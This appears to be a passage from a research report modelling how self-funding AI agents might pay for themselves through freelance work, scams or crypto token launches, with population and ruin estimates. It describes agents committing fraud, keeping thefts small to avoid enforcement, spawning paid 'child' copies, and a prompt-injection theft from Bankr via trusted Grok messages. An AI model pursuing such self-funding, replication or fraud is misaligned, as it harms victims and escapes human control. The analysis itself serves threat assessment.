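Clients are also more likely to want a known person for larger jobs. A client who pays $200 for a logo can throw a bad one away, but one who pays $20,000 for an online shop needs a supplier who will answer questions, sign a contract and fix the shop when it breaks. The projects large enough for an agent to make money are therefore closer to the size at which clients start to care who does the work. Upwork doesn't publish what share of its jobs depend on a known person, but its contracts of $100,000 or more grew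 by 7% over the year to the third quarter.

Clients can also use AI to do the small jobs themselves. Hayden Brown, Upwork's chief executive, said in August that lower-complexity work "continues to shift toward automation". When a client who used to pay $200 for a report gets one from a chatbot subscription, the money goes to the model company or stays with the client. Upwork's clients spent $36 million less in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, probably in part for this reason, although Brown also blamed a difficult business environment. Self-funding agents face the same competition because clients can rent the same models. The agents can charge for saving clients time and checking the work, but for little else.

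AI has also created new work, most of it for people. Upwork's clients spent $112 million on freelancers with AI skills in the third quarter, up 55% from a year earlier and about 12% of all spending on the platform. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of work and combining tasks in new ways, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI and freelancers work well together, but the finding is consistent with Upwork's spending figures. It suggests demand is moving towards larger projects that combine several kinds of work, whereas most projects in the Remote Labor Index are self-contained.

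Upwork's newest service, Upwork Now, connects an AI agent or a client with a freelancer who is online and ready to start. The company opened a trial version to the public with its third-quarter results. An agent could use it to hire a freelancer for the part of a job it can't do, and the freelancer's pay would add to the agent's running costs.

### Selling products instead of labour

An agent that nobody will hire can still make and sell products such as apps or data files. Buyers care less about who made a product than clients do about who does the work, and the agent can sell the same product many times.

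Articles are the cheapest product to make. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about 10 cents a post and $29 a day, slightly more than the illustrative agent earns. In Vermeulen's race, however, one agent wrote 412 posts in a week and earned nothing. Posts like these earn money from readers' attention, and agents can write far more of them than people can read, so earnings per post would probably fall quickly if thousands of agents tried the same thing.

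A more promising approach is to collect information that a particular group of buyers needs. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in One Useful Thing, a newsletter about using AI, describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of the owner's time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a service that tells equipment makers' sales representatives about park and water projects before local governments ask for bids. To produce the first issues, the model read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments.

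The $20,000 is the owner's target. If the business reached it, it would bring in $55 a day, enough to cover an agent that costs $20 a day but not one that costs $133. A copy of the agent couldn't sell the same briefing to the same sales representatives, so it would need another region or industry. A population that supported itself this way would grow only as fast as its members could find new niches. This makes the total market hard to estimate and is one reason the market sizes below vary so widely.

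### Three estimates of capturable revenue

The low case counts only Upwork and assumes that agents can do 8% of the work and win 1% of the money for it. The 8% comes from applying the second-best model's score of 21.3% to the 23 categories in the test and zero to the other 41. The middle case doubles the market and applies Fable 5.2's score in the same way, so agents can do 15% of the work. It assumes that they win a tenth of the money for that work, because many clients want a person or use AI themselves, and because agents cut their prices. The high case assumes that the market is ten times the size of Upwork, that agents have a 41% success rate in every category, and that they win half the money.

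The table shows how many agents each result could support at two daily running costs, the illustrative $20 and the $133 that Bottleneck Labs' agents spent on their models.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market, after platform fees | $2.9 billion | $5.8 billion | $29 billion |
| Share of work agents can do | 8% | 15% | 41% |
| Share of that money they win | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Capturable revenue (M) per year | $2.3 million | $87 million | $5.9 billion |
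| Agents at $20 a day | 320 | 12,000 | 810,000 |
| Agents at $133 a day | 48 | 1,800 | 120,000 |

These are the populations if agents never stop. If 1% stop each day and creating a new agent costs as much as running one for 15 days, every population in the table is 13% smaller. The $20 row also fits the low case best, because an agent that reaches Fable 5.2's score may need up to $150 for each attempt, so one that works most days would cost closer to $133.

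The middle case is close to the $100 million in the previous section, partly by luck, since a different guess for any of the three factors would have changed it. Even the high case supports fewer than half of the 1.7 million rogue AIs in Ånestrand's scenario for mid-2027. The rest would need other income, which is possible in the scenario because many of its agents break the law.

The share of the money that agents would win is the least certain factor. It varies fifty-fold between the low and high cases, compared with tenfold for market size and about fivefold for the share of work agents can do. The test scores at least constrain the estimate of how much work agents can do. If Fable 5.2's successors passed every project in the Remote Labor Index, the middle case would rise 2.4-fold, to about $210 million a year. Those models would also make it easier for clients to do the work themselves,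 which would lower the share that agents win.

The one large group of agents with published figures is nearer the low case. If iLands' 70,000 agents each spent $0.23 a day and earned back a fifth of that, they would have earned about $1.2 million a year, some of it from each other. They had been selling to the public for only two months, mostly by email and with small budgets, so agents with better models and established accounts might earn more.

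A platform could narrow the range considerably with an experiment that lets some agents bid openly, labeled as AI, and records how often clients hire them and at what price compared with similarly rated people. Upwork already receives proposals that freelancers send from AI tools, so it could start by comparing how often those and other proposals succeed, although each still has a person's name and reviews attached.

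## How much money do scams and fraud take in?

Victims told the FBI they lost $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, more than five times the roughly $3.7 billion a year that clients spend on the freelance platform Upwork. Some self-funding agents would probably try to make money from fraud, as the Qwen agent did by sending unsolicited invoices.

The revenue an agent could capture from crime is harder to estimate than its revenue from lawful work, because scammers don't publish accounts. Most published totals are based on victims' losses, and an agent would keep only part of what its victims lost.

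### Who counts the losses

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints that people and companies send to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. The center received 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, with losses totaling $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of the losses, from 452,868 complaints. The rest came from other crimes, such as data breaches. FBI analysts review complaints and remove duplicates where they can, but the loss amounts are based on what victims report.

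The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, pools reports from nearly 180 sources. Consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses for 2025, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), an FTC statement to Congress. The FBI is one of the sources, so adding its total to the FTC's would count some losses twice.

Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026) reports that criminals stole £1.28 billion ($1.72 billion) in the United Kingdom in 2025, in 4.06 million cases confirmed by banks and card companies. UK Finance (2026), the industry body that collects the figures, counts each defrauded card or account as a case, so one person can appear several times. The average loss is about £315 per case, compared with about $39,000 per fraud complaint to the FBI. Banks record every misused card they confirm, but few people report losses of a few hundred dollars to the FBI.

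Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counts the money that reaches scammers' wallets. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), Burns Koven, who runs the company's threat research, put the worldwide total for 2025 at no less than $14 billion and expected it to pass $17 billion as Chainalysis identified more wallets. Such revisions can be large. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the estimate of all illicit cryptocurrency in 2023, which covers more than scams, from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year.

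| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| UK Finance | fraud that UK banks and card companies confirmed, 2025 | $1.72 billion |
| Chainalysis | cryptocurrency traced to scams worldwide, 2025 | at least $14 billion |
| FTC | losses that US consumers reported, 2025 | $15.9 billion |
| FBI | losses that people and companies reported, 2025 | $20.9 billion |
| Consumer Federation of America | estimate that includes unreported losses, 2025 | $148.2 billion |
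| FTC, highest estimate | consumer losses including unreported ones, 2024 | $195.9 billion |

### How much goes unreported

The last two totals in the table are several times larger than the others because they include unreported losses. The FTC cites research in which 4.8% of the victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about companies. If the other victims lost as much on average, actual losses would be 21 times the reported ones, but people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain. The FTC (2025) describes sending 736,375 payments of about $35 each to customers of a company it accused of selling needless computer repairs, and most people would not report a loss of that size.

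The size of the correction therefore depends on how many large losses go unreported. The FTC's highest estimate for 2024 is about 16 times what consumers reported that year. For people aged 60 and over, Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year* gives the FTC's range as $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method. That is about 4 to 34 times the $2.4 billion they reported.

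The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that Americans lost $148 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, about seven times the FBI's total (*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). Its estimate for 2024 was $119 billion, also about seven times the FBI's total (*The Scam Economy*, 2026). The 25.8% increase in the group's estimate for 2025 therefore matches the FBI's increase and is not separate evidence that fraud is growing.

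The payment records suggest that a sevenfold correction may be too high. The Consumer Federation estimates that Americans lost $80.7 billion in 2025 to crimes involving cryptocurrency, nearly five times what Chainalysis expects to find for scams worldwide. Some of the gap arises because the FBI applies its cryptocurrency label to any complaint that mentions virtual currency, regardless of the crime or how the victim paid. Chainalysis also misses wallets it has not identified. But even if its total doubled, as its figure for all illicit cryptocurrency in 2023 nearly did, the Consumer Federation's estimate would still be more than twice as high.

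### How much the criminals keep

A victim's final loss can be smaller than the amount the scammer took. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports that British victims authorised £576.4 million in payments to scammers in 2025, and that banks and other payment companies reimbursed £354.3 million, leaving victims with a final loss of about £222 million. Reimbursement moves the loss to the banks and gives them a reason to block such payments.

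Authorities also stop some money before criminals can use it. In 2025 an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds acted in 3,900 cases and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. The frozen money was less than 4% of the fraud losses that people reported to the FBI, because the team acted in fewer than one case for every hundred fraud complaints. Its cases averaged about $298,000, so it evidently concentrates on large thefts.

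Scammers then have to pay whoever launders the money. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites Chainalysis' estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, $16.1 billion of it through Chinese-language networks. Both figures cover all kinds of crime and measure the money laundered, not the launderers' fees.

According to the FBI, organised groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams with the forced labour of trafficking victims. Burns Koven estimates that hundreds of thousands of people are held in scam compounds. Agents would do this work with computing, which the $20 running cost already covers, but they would still lose revenue to laundering fees and seizures. None of these sources gives the combined loss from fees and seizures, so the estimates below assume that agents keep between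 30% and 70% of what they take.

### Does AI make scams more profitable?

The clearest figures come from Chainalysis, which compared scams whose wallets had paid sellers of AI tools with scams whose wallets had not. The AI-linked scams took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with an average of $719,000 for the others. The median AI-linked scam took in $4,838 a day, and the median for the others was $518.

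Burns Koven suggests that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once and makes larger scams more persuasive. Her figures support the first explanation better than the second. AI-linked scams received an average of 35.1 payments a day, compared with 3.89 for the others, a ninefold difference that nearly matches the difference in daily revenue. Dividing daily revenue by daily payments gives about $138 per payment for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. These estimates are rough because they mix medians with averages, but they suggest that payments were about the same size in both groups.

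The FBI's figures are similar. Complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $40,000 in 2025, almost the same as fraud complaints in general. The 22,364 complaints reported losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all losses reported to the FBI. The FBI counts any complaint that refers to AI, so the total can include a fake investment in an AI company, and it misses cases in which the victim never realised that a scammer had used AI.

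Neither source shows that AI caused the higher revenue. Well-funded criminal groups are more likely to buy AI tools, and they would probably take in more money than other scammers even without them. Burns Koven also reports that scams which buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times as effective in dollar terms as ordinary ones, but this probably has more to do with who buys the accounts than with what the accounts add. On the other hand, many scammers buy AI tools with ordinary payments that Chainalysis can't see, so some scams in its comparison group also use AI, which would hide part of any real effect.

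Burns Koven says that AI can make scams cheaper but gives no cost figures, so there is no measured profit to put into the growth formula. The $518 a day can't be used as an agent's revenue because it is what an operation takes in, and one operation may employ many people. Chainalysis finds scams by the payments they receive, so its data omits attempts that earned nothing.

### Would more scammers take more money?

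Losses that people reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025. The amount victims lose each year is not fixed, so new scammers don't necessarily take their money from existing ones. But nobody counts the scammers, and a rise in reporting would also push up reported losses.

More fraud has usually brought in more money, though often less per victim. In the United Kingdom, cases rose by 11% in 2025 and losses by only 4%, so the average case brought in about 6% less. In the FBI's figures, complaints of investment fraud rose by 52% and losses by 32%, so the average loss fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. For impersonation of government officials, complaints rose by 87% and losses by 97%, so the average loss rose.

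Suppose total takings grow with the square root of the number of scammers, which roughly fits the British and investment-fraud figures. If agents doubled the number of scammers, total takings would rise by 41% and average takings per scammer would fall by 29%. The agents would then take about 71% of what the existing criminals took before. Somewhat more than half of that would be new losses, and the rest would be money the existing criminals would otherwise have taken.

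Defenders also adapt as fraud grows. In 2025 the FBI notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, 78% of whom had not known they were victims. It estimates that these warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. But scammers can switch methods too. UK losses from payments that customers authorised rose by 19% in 2025, while other fraud losses, such as those from stolen card details, fell by about 6%. Payment Expert describes this as a shift from technical attacks to targeting people directly.

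The official response is slow, especially across borders. *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that at least 13 federal agencies work against scams, largely independently. The FTC calls international cases difficult and expensive and prefers to pursue the American companies that help foreign scammers. Self-funding agents would be vulnerable to the same approach, because most of them would depend on a few companies for models, servers and payments.

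Agents would also have to compete with scammers who already use AI. Burns Koven expects almost all scams to use it eventually. If that happens, AI will give an agent no advantage over other scammers except lower labour costs.

### Three estimates of capturable criminal revenue

The low case starts from the $17.7 billion of fraud that people reported to the FBI. The middle case multiplies that by 4.2, the lowest correction for underreporting in the FTC's range for older people, which gives about $75 billion. The high case uses the FTC's highest estimate, $196 billion. All three cover mainly American losses, so a worldwide total would be larger.

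Agents would take only part of this money. Complaints that mention AI account for 4.3% of the losses in the FBI's figures, and people probably ran most of those scams. Self-funding agents therefore take 1% of the money in the middle case, 0.1% in the low case and 10% in the high case. These shares are guesses, as are the shares that agents keep after laundering and seizures.

| | Low | Middle | High |
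|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud losses per year | $17.7 billion | $75 billion | $196 billion |
| Share that agents take | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Share they keep after laundering and seizures | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Capturable revenue (M) per year | $5.3 million | $375 million | $13.7 billion |
| Agents at $20 a day, no losses | 730 | 51,000 | 1.9 million |

The revenue that agents could capture is two to four times the estimate for lawful revenue in each case. The high case could support the 1.7 million rogue AIs in Ånestrand's scenario for mid-2027, but only if each costs $20 a day to run. At $30 a day, the lower estimate for running Agent-2, it would support about 1.25 million.

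Enforcement reduces these populations because each agent must also earn enough to replace agents that stop operating. The next table uses the ceiling formula with a start-up cost of $300.

| Agents that stop each day | Revenue each agent needs per day | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $23 | 630 | 45,000 | 1.6 million |
| 3% | $29 | 500 | 35,000 | 1.3 million |
| 10% | $50 | 290 | 21,000 | 750,000 |

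At a loss rate of 10% a day, an agent lasts ten days on average and has to earn two and a half times its running cost. The illustrative agent's $25 a day is too little for the lower two rows, which apply only if crime brings in considerably more.

Closing accounts doesn't always put scammers out of business. When the messaging service Telegram removed accounts belonging to Huione, a marketplace for scammers and money launderers, its sellers moved to other platforms with little interruption. An agent that moves this way keeps running but has to pay for new accounts. If they cost as much as starting a new agent, the carrying capacity falls as much as it would if the agent had stopped.

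Agents could take small amounts to try to avoid attention, since large thefts are more likely to reach the FBI's team. If each victim lost $35 and the agent kept half, it would need more than one victim a day to earn $23. By comparison, Bottleneck Labs' seven agents sold nothing in three days. Larger thefts need fewer victims, but the income is irregular, so they carry the same risk of early bankruptcy as large freelance projects.

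Enforcement could also lower the population without stopping more agents. Stricter identity checks would raise the start-up cost, and faster freezes would reduce the share of the money that agents keep. In the middle case, the carrying capacity would be about 8,600 agents with a loss rate of 10% and a start-up cost of $1,000, compared with 45,000 at 1% and $300. If agents also kept only a quarter of what they took, it would fall to about 4,300.

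## Can token launches fund AI agents?

An agent that can't find clients could try to raise money by issuing a cryptocurrency token and earning from the people who trade it. A launch costs a few dollars and requires no bank account or finished product. A handful of tokens have brought AI projects large sums within months, but most tokens attract hardly any trading, and the income from a successful one usually declines.

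### How a token launch pays its issuer

A token is a tradable unit of value recorded on a blockchain. A memecoin is a token based on an internet joke or trend, and it usually has no use except trading. One example is Dogecoin, which two software engineers created as a joke in 2013 (Mancino, 2025, *The Memecoin Phenomenon*). Agent tokens, which are tied to a particular AI agent, can have other uses. According to The Block's *What are AI agent tokens?*, some give holders access to the agent, a vote on its development or a share of its revenue, but many work essentially as memecoins.

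Websites called launchpads automate the launch. Marino, Naviglio and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*, describe the steps on Pump.fun, a launchpad on the Solana blockchain. A program creates 1 billion tokens and offers 793 million of them for sale. Buyers pay in SOL, Solana's own currency, and a formula called a bonding curve sets the price:

x × y = constant

Here x is an amount of SOL, y is a number of tokens, and the token's price is x/y, so each purchase raises the price and each sale lowers it. At launch x is 30 SOL, which exist only in the formula, and y is 1.073 billion tokens. Once buyers have put in 85 SOL, or about $17,000 at the September 2025 price of $200 per SOL, the token's price is almost 15 times higher than at launch. The token then "graduates", meaning the program moves the 85 SOL, along with 207 million tokens it had held back, to an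 ordinary exchange.

The issuer can earn money by holding some of the tokens and selling them later. Spending 1 SOL at launch buys about 34 million tokens, or 3.4% of the supply. Selling them just before graduation brings in about 12 SOL, turning $200 into nearly $2,500, and cuts the price by about a fifth. Marino and colleagues show that the issuer gets more by selling just before graduation than just after, because the 30 SOL in the formula disappear at graduation and the same sale then lowers the price more. Issuers therefore have a reason to sell early, which makes their tokens less likely to graduate.

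The issuer also receives a cut of the trading fees. Pump.fun charges 1.25% of each trade before graduation and passes 0.3% to the issuer. After graduation, the issuer's cut starts at 0.95% and falls to 0.05% as more SOL goes into the token. If a token graduates without anyone selling, its issuer earns 0.3% of 85 SOL, or about $51, so fees bring in much more only if people keep trading. The issuer can't profit from these fees by trading with itself, because it would pay 1.25% to get 0.3% back. A group of agents that bought one another's tokens would lose money the same way.

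### Truth Terminal and GOAT

Truth Terminal, the best-known AI to make money from a token, did not issue the token. Andy Ayrey built the chatbot to write its own posts on X. BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025) reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, which the chatbot said it would use to start a money-making operation and get a chance to "escape into the wild". On 10 October 2024, an anonymous account replied to one of Truth Terminal's posts with a link to a new memecoin, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT).

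Truth Terminal had talked about launching its own token but endorsed GOAT instead, according to The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop*. People then began sending GOAT and other tokens to accounts belonging to Ayrey and the bot. According to an article on dev.ua, the bot's wallet held about $50 million at its peak in 2025, and GOAT's total value passed $1 billion. Most of the bot's wealth came from gifts, which people had reason to send because a post from the bot could raise a token's price. The Block reports that the bot's holdings of another memecoin, Fartcoin, made it a millionaire on paper.

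Ayrey controlled the bot's wallet but planned to transfer it to a legal entity. In October 2024, a spelling mistake in one of the bot's posts set off a fall in GOAT's price, and Ayrey answered questions about his own holdings. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that he held 1.25 million GOAT, worth $490,000, and had not traded any of it.

### Virtuals and ai16z

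Two platforms made agent tokens much more common. Virtuals Protocol, a launchpad for agents, began issuing tokens on a bonding curve in October 2024, and its users had launched more than 17,000 agents by September 2025. The ai16z project used a token to fund a trading agent and published the agent's software, ElizaOS, for others to build on. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) traced the funds in the public wallets, or treasuries, of agent projects on both platforms. The next table compares the peak value of three of these tokens with the most each treasury ever held.

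| Project | Peak value of all its tokens | Date of that peak | Most the treasury held | Days of running one agent at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | $2.7 billion | 9 January 2025 | $23.0 million | 1.1 million |
| Vader AI (Virtuals) | $143 million | 2 January 2025 | $27,470 | 1,374 |
| Axelrod (Virtuals) | $22.7 million | 21 May 2025 | $2,244 | 112 |

A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, most of which the agent does not own. Axelrod's token was worth $22.7 million on paper, but Axelrod's treasury could have kept one illustrative agent running for less than four months. The treasury figures may also overstate what the agents could spend, because the treasuries consisted largely of small tokens whose prices would fall if an agent sold them in bulk. By 30 November 2025, the ai16z treasury had fallen to $138,957.

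Tokens from the 11 projects whose returns Yu and colleagues analysed, including Truth Terminal, fell 88% to 99% from their highs. The 925,323 wallets that had held them had lost a combined $191.7 million by the end of February 2026. Sixty-two percent of the wallets lost money, and 1% of the profitable wallets took 81% of the gains. Two of the three researchers work for Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrency, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the losses.

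It is also unclear how much the agents did themselves. A blockchain records what a wallet bought and sold, but not whether software or a person gave the order. Yu and colleagues could not confirm that any of the projects traded without human help. The ElizaOS team told them that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. If so, an agent without human help can't count on making its token money last by investing it.

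### Launches by agents in 2026

A second wave of agent tokens began in late January 2026 with Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On 2 February, users and agents created 21,870 tokens on Clanker, a launchpad on Base, the blockchain run by the exchange Coinbase. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* reports three cases from that week in which AI agents were paid, or might have been.

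Clawnch, a new launchpad, let agents issue tokens and collect the fees. By 3 February, agents had launched more than 8,600 tokens through it and earned over $1.3 million, or about $151 per token. That would cover an illustrative agent's costs for a week. A few tokens probably earned far more than this average, while thousands probably earned nothing.

The CLAWD token is named after an agent that the Ethereum developer Austin Griffith built to write blockchain apps. Someone other than Griffith or the agent launched the token and directed all the trading fees to the agent. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Deployers Rally as CLAWD Surges* put the token's value at around $30 million, and DeFi Prime's *The AI Agent Economy Onchain* says that the agent wrote its own contract to lock up the proceeds.

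The third token, MOLT, was named after Moltbook, although The Defiant couldn't establish whether Moltbook was involved. MOLT's value peaked at $93 million after its launch on 30 January and had fallen to $25.7 million by 3 February. Traders exchanged more than $100 million of it in the first 24 hours, so its issuer could have earned a great deal.

DeFi Prime also reports that agents have started "child" copies on rented servers and paid for them in bitcoin. This would be the closest thing yet to a population that pays for its own growth, but the report gives no names or amounts and does not say where the bitcoin came from. The Defiant's *The OpenClaw x Crypto Ecosystem* describes the launchpads as mostly very early experiments and finds that agents do relatively little on blockchains, despite the number of tokens about them.

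### How many tokens keep trading

Most tokens fail within minutes. Marino and colleagues tracked all 655,770 tokens that people and programs created on Pump.fun in September 2025. Only 28% reached 30 trades, about 6% attracted $4,000 from buyers, and 4,338, or one in 151, graduated. Half of those graduated within 4.4 minutes. According to Mancino, the share that graduated was also below 2% in the last quarter of 2024, when enthusiasm for tokens was higher.

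Even tokens that attracted buyers usually had a sudden fall in price. Of the 184,282 tokens with at least 30 trades, 92% had at least one "dump", which Marino and colleagues define as a price fall between two trades of more than four times the token's normal variation. Some of these dumps were probably ordinary large sales, but they were concentrated at points where enough money had built up to make selling worthwhile.

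Tokens that reach a public price listing last longer. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, with figures updated to September 2026) followed 275 AI-agent tokens that had a market value in April 2025, and 195 of them (71%) still traded seventeen months later. That rate overstates the survival of launches in general, because price sites list only tokens that have already found some buyers. Among a smaller group of prominent projects, the median survivor kept only 22% of its 2025 value.

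A good record did not improve an issuer's odds much. Marino and colleagues identified the 100 issuers with the best record in the first half of September and followed the 7,183 tokens they issued in the second half. About 0.5% graduated, slightly below the rate for all tokens. An agent that launched tokens in bulk would therefore face roughly the same odds each time. If each launch cost $3, an agent could spend its $300 of start-up money on 100 launches, with a 51% chance that none graduated.

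### A windfall that fades

Suppose a token does succeed. On the first day people trade $200,000 of it, the issuer gets 1% of each trade, and trading then halves every week. The fees start at $2,000 a day, and over the life of the token they add up to

$2,000 × 7 / ln 2 ≈ $20,000

Half of the fees arrive in the first week and three quarters within two weeks. After 47 days, daily fees are below the $20 it costs to run one agent for a day. The decline could easily be faster. MOLT lost almost three quarters of its value in four days, and if trading in the hypothetical token halved every two days, total fees would be less than $6,000.

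The $20,000 would pay for 1,000 days of one agent's running costs, or for 66 new agents at $300 each. A lone agent would be unlikely to use all of it, because at a loss rate of 1% a day an agent lasts 100 days on average and spends about $2,000. More of the money would be used if it were spread across many agents. But if the agents earn nothing from customers, the total is still limited to about 1,000 agent-days, because 66 agents with $300 each can run for only 15 days.

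The money is worth much more to agents that already make a profit. Their population grows at a rate g from reinvested earnings, and token income of F dollars a day adds F/K new agents a day:

dN/dt = gN + F/K

Starting with 67 agents instead of one saves six doublings, which take the illustrative agents about 250 days without losses and about 630 days if 1% of them stop each day. The fees take several weeks to arrive, which shortens the saving by about a week in both cases. An unprofitable population doesn't get this benefit because its extra agents stop as their money runs out.

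The windfall does not change the size that the population eventually reaches. If tokens bring in T dollars a day on a lasting basis, the carrying capacity becomes

N* = (M + T)/(c + μK)

After a single launch, T falls to zero and the ceiling returns to its old level. The $100-million-a-year market described earlier supports 11,900 agents at a loss rate of 1%. Adding 66 agents would push each agent's revenue slightly below the $23 a day it needs, and half of the excess agents would be gone in about nine days.

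Repeated launches can raise the ceiling for as long as they succeed. One token a month that earns $20,000 brings in an average of $667 a day, enough to support 29 more agents. Supporting all 11,900 agents from tokens alone would take about 14 such tokens every day. At Pump.fun's graduation rate, that means roughly 2,100 launches a day, even if every token that graduated earned the full $20,000. This is a tenth of the site's daily launches in September 2025. The tokens would also need about $28 million of trading a day, a small part of the more than $600 million traded on each of that month's busiest days.

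The harder problem is that all these tokens compete for the same buyers. If the number of tokens doubles and traders spend no more, the average token earns half as much. On a $600 million day at the height of the market, a 0.3% fee would give issuers $1.8 million. An equal split among the 243,123 addresses that issued tokens that month would give each about $7.40, well below an agent's running cost.

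The market for agent tokens has become more crowded. Shen and colleagues counted 275 tokens in April 2025, with a median value of $5.2 million, and 979 in September 2026, with a median value of $234,397. They had widened their search in between, which explains part of the difference. But the original 275 also lost 36% of their combined value, so money was not arriving as fast as new tokens. In May 2026, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) found that Virtuals accounted for about 90% of the combined value of 13 listed agent projects, and that most tokens for individual applications were worth less than $1 million.

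Token prices also tend to rise and fall together. Most of the tokens that Yu and colleagues studied peaked within a few weeks of each other around the start of 2025. If a population of agents relied on token income, that income would probably drop for all of them at once, so pooling money would give them little protection.

### Who supplies the money?

Tokens are arguably real funding. Traders' fees arrive in currencies that an agent can spend on servers and model use, and the $1.3 million that agents earned through Clawnch by 3 February is far more than any agent is known to have earned from customers. A token also avoids the obstacles that stopped Bottleneck Labs' agents, because no client has to choose the agent and no bot detector blocks it from the launchpad. The Defiant quotes Cais Manai, a co-founder of the blockchain company TEN Protocol, who argues that software can use a blockchain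 program far more easily than a bank. Tokens can also pay for useful work that has no customers yet, as the CLAWD fees did for Griffith's agent.

Sceptics reply that people supplied both the money and the attention. Tech Policy Press' *the rise and fall and rise again* points out that a person created GOAT and that Ayrey acted on Truth Terminal's behalf. CLAWD had a human issuer and a well-known human developer. The Virtuals team told Yu and colleagues that successful agents tend to have founders who use their real names and know how to trade. Some of Moltbook's supposed agents may not have been agents, since a security flaw let people post as bots and a single bot opened more than 500,000 accounts.

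The sceptics are right about the known successes, but human help with a launch does not by itself make the income a subsidy, since a freelance agent also depends on people for its money. The buyers' reason for paying matters more. A client who buys a floor plan may need another next month, whereas most memecoin buyers hope to resell at a higher price and stop buying when they no longer expect new buyers. The thousandth agent to launch a token would also find it much harder to attract attention than Truth Terminal did, just as copies of Earendel would struggle to sell its story again.

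### Stolen wallets and legal exposure

An agent that has just made money from a token is an attractive target for thieves. The Rogue AI Agent Tracker lists an attack on Bankr, a service whose AI agent trades and launches tokens for its users. The attacker got into 14 wallets, which security reports attributed to a weakness in the way Bankr's agent trusted messages from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankr responded by switching off trades, transfers and new launches, so customers who had lost nothing couldn't move their money either. A self-funding agent in that position could miss its server bill despite having enough money to pay it.

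The Moltbook flaw exposed about 1.5 million API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to online services. An attacker with one of these keys may be able to run up bills on an agent's accounts without touching its wallet. These risks weaken the case for a shared wallet, which lets a population grow faster but allows one theft to take everything. If 66 agents each hold $300 in separate wallets, a thief who breaks into one gets only $300.

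The legal risk falls mainly on people, because a court can't fine a program. Whoever controls the wallet or promotes the token is the obvious target, which may be one reason Ayrey wanted a legal entity to hold Truth Terminal's money. The risk also depends on what the issuer promises. A token that offers a share of an agent's revenue looks much like a share in a company, and many countries regulate selling such investments to the public. A memecoin that promises nothing may avoid those rules, but an issuer who promotes a token and then sells into the demand could still be accused of fraud.

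Yu and colleagues compare holders' gains and losses to those in Ponzi schemes, in which later investors' money pays earlier ones, but add that the platforms do not necessarily promise returns or intend the losses. An agent that launched thousands of tokens and sold its own share of each would leave a permanent public record of every sale. Regulators or launchpads could act on that record by closing the agent's accounts, which would raise the loss rate, or by requiring a registered company behind each launch, which would raise the start-up cost.

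## Do thin margins leave a small stable population or none?

If luck played no part, a thin margin would leave a small, steady population. Suppose the first agent in a market can earn $25 a day, and each agent that joins lowers every agent's daily revenue by half a cent. If 1% of agents are lost each day, the illustrative agent needs $23 a day to cover its costs and replacements. The population therefore settles at 400, where revenue falls to $23. If the first agent could earn only $23.50, the population would settle at 100. At $23.10 it would settle at 20, and at $23 or less it would disappear.

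In this model the 20 agents survive indefinitely, but they depend on a difference of 10 cents a day. A 1% rise in running cost would eliminate them and cut the population of 100 to 60. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose by 38% in the five months to March 2026, so a population this close to its limit would need unusually steady prices to survive.

### Why profitable agents go broke

An insurance company collects steady premiums and pays claims at irregular times, so it can run out of money even if it makes a profit on average. An agent with steady costs and irregular customers has the same problem in reverse. *Parisian Ruin of the Brownian Motion Risk Model* (2016) gives the standard formula for an insurer whose reserve rises steadily but also moves up and down at random. Applied to an agent, the chance of eventually going broke is

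e^(−2dx/σ²)

Here x is the money in the agent's wallet, d is its average daily surplus, and σ is the standard deviation of its daily result, which measures how much that result varies from day to day. An agent with a one-in-five chance each day of finding a $125 job earns $25 a day on average, with a σ of $50. The next table uses that σ and a wallet of $300. The figures for 30 and 100 days come from a companion formula in *Ruin probability with Parisian delay for a spectrally negative Lévy risk process* (2010).

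| Average daily surplus | Broke within 30 days | Broke within 100 days | Broke eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 27% | 55% | 100% |
| $1 | 24% | 48% | 79% |
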